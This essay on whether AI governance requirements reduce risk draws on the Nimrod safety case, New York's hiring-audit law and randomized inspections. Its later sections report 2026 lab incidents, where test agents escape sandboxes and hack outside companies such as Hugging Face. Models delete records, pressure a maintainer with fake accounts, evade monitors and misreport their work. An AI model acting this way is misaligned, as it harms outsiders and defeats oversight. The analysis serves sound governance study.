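The Automated Vehicles Act comes closest to a driving test, although its full scheme has no track record yet. In California, a regulator has already used its power to withdraw approval. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Within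 days, Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide.

A system is harder to withdraw once people depend on it. If the retailer has dismissed its refund staff, switching off the agent leaves thousands of customers waiting, so a manager may tolerate errors that would have stopped the launch. An expiry date helps because permission then ends unless someone renews it. Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it only once, by up to a year.

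Permission can also grow in stages. Researchers, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 described graduated autonomy, in which a deployer relaxes its approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates reliability. Amazon Web Services has designed a version in which the system starts with mandatory human oversight and automatically reduces an agent's autonomy when it detects a security problem. The retailer could let its agent pay refunds of up to $20 at first and raise the limit to $50 after 3,000 audited refunds without a serious error. By the rule of three, this record would support an estimate of at most one serious error per 1,000 refunds. At 500 refunds a day, the worst daily loss would rise from $10,000 to $25,000.

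The record would be weaker evidence about a $500 limit, because larger refunds attract more determined fraudsters. A new model would also need its own record, and the retailer would have to watch for the agent behaving better when it detects an audit. The retailer should set the error rate that would return the limit to $20 before raising the limit, while nobody depends on the higher one.

Someone also has to decide on each increase in autonomy. Otherwise, staged autonomy can become the gradual drift that some financial companies experienced. Doctronic's agreement ties its phases to patient numbers, although Utah officials say the company must also demonstrate consistent safety before moving on. HealthDay reports that two of the companies approved in October, August AI and Expect Fitness, need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight.

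## When compliance lowers risk and when it exists only on paper

Premise (b) of the permission claim is that a deployer can meet a requirement without making harm less likely or less severe. This has happened in aviation and hiring, where organisations produced the required documents but left the danger largely unchanged. But requirements, including paperwork ones, have sometimes worked. Random safety inspections in California cut workplace injuries by about 9%, and 14 American states reduced reported toxic pollution by requiring factories to write plans that they mostly did not have to carry out.

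### Why rules and practice drift apart

John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations need customers, investors and regulators to see them as properly run, so they adopt structures that people associate with good management, such as a safety department. If these structures don't suit the work, an organisation can keep them separate from it. The department writes policies, staff carry on as before, and managers avoid looking closely enough to expose the difference, without anyone having to lie. The retailer might set up an AI risk committee because its bank expects one, and the committee might meet every quarter without ever changing a setting on the refund agent.

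An auditor may not notice that compliance exists only on paper. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that when auditors cannot easily check the work itself, they check the organisation's own system of controls, and that organisations respond by producing whatever records an audit needs. An auditor can confirm in an hour that the retailer keeps a log and that somebody signs a monthly review, but will find it much harder to tell whether the reviewer would recognise a doctored photograph. Reed and colleagues see the same weakness in the EU AI Act. A regulator can verify that a company tested its system and completed the documents without judging the quality of either, and the public is safer only if legislators chose the right procedures.

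Courts can make the problem worse. Lauren Edelman and colleagues, in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), analysed 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated a grievance procedure or an anti-discrimination policy as a sign that the employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether it worked. Kimberly Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that if a compliance programme lowers a company's liability whether or not it prevents misconduct, the company has a reason to buy the cheapest programme that will satisfy a court. Regulators can create a similar incentive. Reed and colleagues note that a British firm that has followed its regulator's guidance may only have to correct a failure going forward.

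Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished policies that staff ignore from policies that staff follow without achieving their purpose. The retailer's employee might skip her weekly review of the refund log, or she might complete it every week using a log that leaves out the photographs she would need to spot a fraud. An auditor who asks for the dates of the reviews will catch the skipped reviews but not the useless ones, and stricter enforcement would only produce more useless reviews.

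### When it pays not to know

A company may also prefer weak monitoring because good monitoring creates evidence against it. Reed and colleagues argue that a firm that monitors very little can plausibly say it did not know about a problem, but loses that excuse and has to act if it monitors thoroughly. The danger is greatest when the knowledge comes too late to prevent the harm but early enough to establish who was responsible.

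One finding can also be evidence of several breaches. If a bank monitors a lending agent to satisfy its financial regulator and finds that the agent is biased, the same report may be evidence that the bank breached financial rules, data protection law and the EU AI Act. The AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system when it has reason to think the system may present a risk, and a deployer that has not checked is much less likely to have such a reason.

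This weakens premise 3 of the bounding claim, that governance requirements make an agent's risk measurable. They may do so in principle, but the organisation best placed to measure the risk can be the one with most to lose from the result. The German banks that understated their borrowers' risk had a similar conflict of interest, although they at least had to produce a risk estimate.

Regulators can reduce the incentive by being more lenient with people who report their own mistakes. The UK's data protection regulator promises to take self-reporting into account when it decides on penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration goes further and generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. A similar rule for agents would need an exception for deployers that found a serious fault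 and left the agent running.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a duct at about 400°C, in a part of the fuselage where the crew could not reach the fire and no automatic system could put it out. The dangerous layout resulted from the original duct of about 1969 and modifications in about 1979 and 1989.

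The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case for the Nimrod, which was supposed to identify hazards like this one. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and regulations had required one for every type of military aircraft since September 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, the ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

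The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave wrote that report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the fire hazard went unaddressed. BAE Systems listed it as hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. The company left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including H73. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the work was finished and did not disclose how much was missing. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ did so without reading any of them.

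The ministry's team then had to settle the outstanding hazards itself, and it classified H73 as "Tolerable". Someone with authority had accepted a risk that had not been measured. A warning also came from outside the paperwork in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

On paper, the Nimrod had a risk assessment, an organisation responsible for it and an independent check. Each party relied on another to have done the thinking, and all assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Haddon-Cave added in a later speech to engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that none of the personnel at the Nimrod's home base, who saw the fuel leaks, had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

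He found that military safety cases generally had the same faults. They were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were written to show that the equipment was safe rather than to look for reasons it might not be. Auditors examined the process and not the substance. Witnesses at the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

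The Nimrod accident is strong evidence that a detailed governance requirement can fail completely, but a single accident can't show how often this happens. It also partly supports such requirements, because Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the hazard and prevented the loss. He still considers safety cases invaluable, but he wanted them to be short and written by the armed services with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody started by assuming the aircraft was safe. According to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for an independent military airworthiness authority.

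### New York's law on hiring algorithms

The Nimrod's safety case failed because people did the required work badly. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, has a different weakness. It leaves employers to decide whether its requirements apply to them.

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses it must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on its website and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer whose software produced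 a ratio of 0.5 could comply in full, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for employers' audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both.

The study could not establish whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use the software, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might be breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell which is true. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other, or overrules other conclusions. Two employers could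 therefore use identical software and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but one other said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York in order to comply.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked surprisingly good. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not explain why.

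A simple calculation shows why an employer might do this. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 30% chance that its audit will reveal a low ratio and bring a lawsuit costing $2 million. The expected cost of publishing is

0.3 × $2 million = $600,000.

The law's maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one that lasts all year. Even if the retailer were certain to be fined, it would lose less by staying silent. If the chance of a year's fines were 5%, the expected fine would be $27,375. An applicant might still sue without the audit, but she would find it harder to prove her case. A company that reasons this way is better off never commissioning the audit.

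The audits that employers do publish can also mislead. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Missing data was a serious problem. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. Now suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and 15 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women is 57 out of 150, or 38%, and the ratio falls to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 once they allowed for such missing data.

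An active regulator might have corrected some of these problems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants rarely know that software has scored them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. Of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had a workbook for such reviews but had not used it.

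Employers judged whether the law applied to them, and the department checked some of their documents but missed most of what a second review found. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and says it will interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. City government has a similar difficulty with its own systems. A separate state audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

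### Random inspections in California

The best evidence that a requirement can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. The effect of an ordinary inspection is hard to measure because inspectors often visit workplaces after an accident. These workplaces already have more injuries than others, and their injury rates usually fall after a bad year even without an inspection.

California's safety regulator avoided both problems by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign of harm to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

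The study measured injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, rather than employers' own injury logs. Inspectors often tell employers to keep better logs, so an inspection can make recorded injuries rise while real injuries fall. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) described very large factories whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The study still found an effect in the fifth year after the inspection, the last year it examined.

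The regulator selected workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the list it selected from and had to construct their own comparison group, so the US Department of Labor's review of the study rates the evidence as "moderate". A later experiment supports the result. The federal regulator used a lottery to assign some inspections in a programme aimed at especially dangerous workplaces, typically with two to four times the national injury rate (Arnold Ventures, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by the same three researchers, estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

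### Plans, pledges and certificates

Inspectors in California enforced specific rules, such as how to guard a machine. Most requirements for AI agents are closer to what Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, calls management-based regulation. The government requires each company to study its own risks and write a plan, without prescribing the method or the result. A sceptic would expect this to produce mostly paperwork.

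Lori Bennear studied laws in fourteen states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals, generally without requiring them to carry out the plan. She compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws. Those subject to the laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, although the effect faded after about six years. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study that used differences in when states adopted such programmes, also found strong evidence that they can affect toxic releases.

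The factories reported these figures themselves, and only if they used more than a set amount of a chemical. In a later paper, *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might have come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold. The planning laws probably reduced pollution, but by less than the reported decline.

The chemical industry's own programme did worse. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Canada's chemical industry association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles. The main American association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. For more than a decade, nobody outside the companies checked whether they followed it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members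 with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996 and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have outside the programme.

The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by 69%. A likely explanation is that a voluntary programme can help companies do what already benefits them. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while most of the damage from pollution falls on other people.

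To be certified under OHSAS 18001, an international safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced, a company had to identify hazards, set objectives, train staff and pass an outside audit. The standard set no limit on injuries. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel, 2024) estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses at American workplaces by about 20%.

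Safer companies are more likely to volunteer, which can bias comparisons like this one. Levine warned Congress about this when discussing a federal scheme whose members had injury rates far below average. The scheme admitted only workplaces with below-average rates, so its members would have looked safe even if joining had no effect. Viswanathan and colleagues reduced this bias by following each workplace over time and comparing it with similar workplaces that had no certificate, but they could not assign certificates at random.

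Companies also chose and paid their own OHSAS auditors, as employers do under Local Law 144. This can make audits less reliable, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories, all required to have private auditors measure their pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

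### What separated the programmes that worked

The four programmes differed in several ways at once:

| Programme | Who checked? | What was the penalty? | Where did the outcome data come from? | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's random inspections | State inspectors, on site | Fines and orders to fix hazards | Insurance claims | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Pollution planning laws | State officials, who mostly checked that a plan existed | Penalties for having no plan | Factories' reports to a public register | About 30% lower releases, fading after six years |
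| Responsible Care before outside audits | The companies themselves | In practice, none | The same public register, and accident reports | More pollution, but fewer accidents |
| OHSAS 18001 | Private auditors paid by the company | Loss of the certificate | Employers' injury records | About 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |

Outside inspection and penalties seem to help, but they don't explain every row of the table. The planning laws reduced pollution even though officials rarely judged the plans. One reason may be that factories pay for the chemicals they waste, so managers who had to record where the chemicals went sometimes found ways to save money. This explanation would also fit the mixed results of Responsible Care. Requiring a company to study a risk may be enough when the company bears the cost, but it is much less reliable when somebody else does. Four programmes are too few to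 prove this, but it agrees with the economics of liability described earlier.

A required risk assessment could therefore work well against wrong refunds by the refund agent, which cost the retailer $40 each. It would be less reliable at protecting an independent seller who has to pay for a fraud out of their balance.

The effects are also moderate. An inspection that prevents one injury in eleven is worth having, but the other ten injuries still happen. Levine estimated, with many assumptions, that each inspection saved society about $230,000 over five years. None of these programmes capped the harm or put a bound on its probability, so they support only the weaker conclusion that some requirements reduce risk.

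In all four cases, researchers could tell whether compliance reduced harm because they measured harm separately from compliance. If they had counted only completed plans or signed pledges, all four would have looked successful. Britain's senior managers' regime still lacks a separate measure of harm, since its main evaluation asked firms for their opinions.

### What companies disclose about their agents

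Nobody has yet published a comparable study of AI agents, one that measures harm and includes a comparison group. The available data are mostly companies' own statements about their agents.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the most careful source, examined public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025 and gave the developers a chance to correct it. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by an outside party for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it, for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

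Certificates were much more common. Of the 30 agents, 25 had some documented compliance standard, typically one for information security or data handling. Such a certificate can be good evidence that a company protects its customers' files, but it is very weak evidence of whether the agent will pay a fraudster. This pattern fits Power's argument, because established audits exist for security controls but mostly not for agent behaviour.

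The index has the same limitation as the New York study. Its figures measure disclosure, not safety. A developer that publishes no test results may have run no tests, or may have run thorough ones and kept the results private to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits. A deployer such as the retailer can't tell which is true, and has no results to use in either case.

Companies that sell governance software publish more dramatic numbers. In a 2025 survey for SailPoint, which sells tools for controlling who and what can access a company's systems, 80% of companies said that their agents had taken unintended actions, while 44% had policies to secure them. This is weak evidence because SailPoint benefits from alarming answers, "unintended action" can mean anything from a data leak to a badly worded email, and, as Meyer and Rowan argued, a company can have a policy without following it. The survey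 also can't show whether companies with policies had fewer problems than those without.

### How far the results carry over to agents

Factory inspectors know what to look for because decades of accidents have shown that unguarded blades are dangerous and that guards help. Some controls on agents are just as easy to inspect, such as the refund limit in the payment software and the procedure for shutting the agent down. The California results are a reasonable guide for these controls but a poor one for defences against a new kind of prompt injection, because inspectors would not know what a good defence looks like.

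Agents also change faster than factories. The effect of a California inspection lasted at least five years, presumably in part because machine guards stay in place once installed. An inspection of an agent, like a test record, can go out of date as soon as the supplier replaces the model. The limits in the payment software would still apply after the change, which is another reason to inspect them first.

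The studies of workplaces and factories also measured common harms. A fall in everyday injuries doesn't show that the chance of an explosion has fallen too, because a company that is good at preventing injuries can still be careless about explosions. A long service record doesn't rule out a rare disaster either, since the Nimrod fleet had flown for more than 30 years before the fire.

Of the things now missing, an independent record of harm would be the easiest to supply. Workers' compensation provided one in California because injured employees had a reason to claim and an insurer kept the files. Payment companies could do the same for purchases and refunds, since customers and sellers dispute transactions they did not authorise and the deployer does not control the number of disputes recorded. Other kinds of harm, such as an altered customer record, currently leave no trace outside the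 deployer's systems.

With such a record, a regulator could choose deployers for inspection at random and compare them with the rest, as Levine urged Congress to do with safety programmes generally. The size of the trial would depend on how common the harm is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9.4% reduction, the regulator would need about 1,700 harmful events in the group without inspections, even if every event were independent. Refund agents that each make five wrong payments a day would produce that many events within days, but the regulator would still need hundreds of retailers because errors at one retailer tend to share a cause. If serious failures happen once in a million requests, 1,000 retailers each handling 1,000 requests a day would take more than four and a half years to produce 1,700 failures.

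## The 2026 incidents at AI laboratories as a test of governance

Nobody has run such a trial, but in 2026 agents caused serious incidents at three organisations that already had much of what governance requirements demand. OpenAI and Anthropic had written safety frameworks, people responsible for applying them, and monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly tests advanced models. In each case, agents being tested for hacking ability acted against outsiders' systems, and nothing stopped them in time. The organisations then disclosed the incidents, and the two companies made changes, some of them expensive.

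### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It ran the agents in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

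The test environment that OpenAI (2026) described as "highly isolated" in its first public statement failed two of the conditions for capped harm. The agents could tamper with part of what confined them, and one route out was still open. OpenAI's description implies that the environment capped harm to outsiders at zero.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several chances the company had to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw that an agent was using an unapproved message board and that agents had reached the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not grasp the significance of the message board. Staff repaired the damage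 and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by 24 July the company faced growing calls to say more. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, which had independently investigated the models' behaviour, published theirs the same day.

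OpenAI already had a better monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that models write down as they work. It covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. The company later ran the recorded activity through an expanded version of the system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the expanded version raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result may overstate how well the system works, since OpenAI had studied the same incident while improving its monitors. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody did in June.

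The design of the test also made trouble more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed kept looking for other ways. A risk assessment could have found this problem beforehand by checking which tasks were solvable.

OpenAI had formally assigned responsibility for safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. But these arrangements focused on the release of models. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, cover externally deployed models and, only "in some cases", models in internal use. The model behind most of the intrusion was a research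 prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Responsibility for the test was divided among many people. One team had seen the agents' behaviour, the on-call staff had received the alarm, and others had to decide whether to restart. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. A requirement to name an owner is meant to settle those questions before anything goes wrong.

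### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million more records and found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents occurred in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had set up the environment wrongly and the internet was open. Anthropic describes what followed:

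- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on.
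- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had believed that the environment limited the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on that one layer of defence. It had monitored some high-risk tests live but had mostly reviewed a sample of records afterwards, and the gap in monitoring was worst for tests run by outside partners.

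Neither company appears to have stated beforehand how likely such an incident was. Anthropic's first search found three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, which gives a rough estimate of one in 23,500 runs. By the rule of three, a tester would have needed about 70,000 runs without an incident to rule out a rate that high. This rate is a poor forecast because four of the six runs attacked the same target and all six came from one partner's environments. But a laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect failures that a few thousand trials would miss.

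Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe. In July the company called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that the models were interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. One of Anthropic's new monitors, tested on the Mythos 5 records, missed the attack because it accepted the model's statements that nothing was real.

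In a simulated version of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its two successors did so about 30% of the time. The successors did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result does not show how they would behave on the real internet.

### The government's own test

AISI's incident also involved Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards removed, but AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. No technical barrier kept the model from reaching outsiders, so the test relied on it staying within its task. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported the incident on 4 August and says no harm resulted.

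In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, the institute replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This supports Singapore's advice not to rely on a limit that exists only in a prompt. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

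The three cases compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should have protected outsiders | A sandbox with no direct internet access | A partner's simulated network | The model's own restraint |
| Probability stated beforehand | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
| How the incident came to light | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, then OpenAI traced it to its own test | Anthropic searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure | AISI disclosed it |
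| Who explained it | OpenAI, with a separate outside investigation | Anthropic, which also gave METR access to records and staff | AISI, in a published report |
| What changed | Stronger isolation, monitoring of tests, new powers to stop them | Several layers of defence, live blocking, rules for outside testers | Anthropic's rules make "no internet" the default for outside testers |

### What this means for a cap enforced by software

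These incidents qualify the earlier claim that the refund agent's $50,000 daily limit holds whatever the agent does. An agent that broke into the payment software could change the limit. Agents got through the defences of Hugging Face, which was also a separate company.

The danger is much smaller for an ordinary deployer. OpenAI's models had instructions to hack, a very large amount of computing power and few safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it supplies with its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. A refund agent that cannot run code has even fewer ways to attack anything. Still, the retailer's limit depends on the software that enforces it, so the retailer should ask its payment company how well that software would resist a capable attacker.

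### Pauses, and a stop that came late

On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

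Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had stopped any development over safety. OpenAI said that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. It had also found signs that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its framework committed it to pausing at that level. This is some of the best evidence that governance requirements limit risk, because a threshold set in advance contributed to a costly decision.

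Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued at the time that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some hacking tests and had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

An incident soon tested OpenAI's new controls. On 20 September, an agent in training got limited internet access and used it to ask a public chatbot questions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run did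 not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

In August OpenAI had announced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that has got past its internet restrictions seems a clear case for the rule, yet the run continued for five times that limit. The harm was slight, but the delay reflects worse on governance than much of what happened in July, because this time the company had the right monitoring and a specific rule that was less than five weeks old.

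OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models, and abandoned the model involved. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

In November the company introduced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a model needs Control Room's permission to produce output, and that output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, the models produce nothing. The mechanism is separate from the research jobs, so it does not depend on each researcher's code.

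Control Room shortens only one part of the delay. If an alert came after 15 minutes, people took 30 minutes to decide and stopping took 35 seconds, a run like September's would last about 46 minutes after the breach instead of about 168. An agent can do a great deal in 46 minutes, nearly all of which would go to detection and human judgement.

Every research job that uses agents must now also have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it will be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Even aviation safety cases can be worthless, as the Nimrod's was. Unlike the Nimrod's, OpenAI's September safety case stated its assumptions plainly enough for the company to see within days which one had failed and to stop other work that depended on it. OpenAI's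 *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the approach with safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before its release.

### A release that a review stopped

A safety review at OpenAI has stopped a model release, which weakens the claim that governance requirements only permit the use of autonomous AI agents. On 28 September the company said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised.

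The decision had a commercial cost. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without help, and the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, whose business it competes for with Anthropic. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek article on Reporter.gr based on the Wall Street Journal's report, calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

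OpenAI's decision to pull the model is weaker evidence that governance limits risk than it looks. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* expected a modified version to follow fairly soon, so the review may have cost OpenAI only weeks of sales. The faults would also have hurt paying customers, who don't want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. As with accidents under Responsible Care, a company may be good at preventing harm that it would pay for itself. A harder test would be whether a company held back a model that its customers loved but that harmed other people.

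The companies' next release decisions may come closer to that. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their companies' strongest models can be released safely. Refusing to release such a model would protect the public from some dangers, but not from incidents like these, which all happened during testing or training.

### Failure of governance, or governance at work

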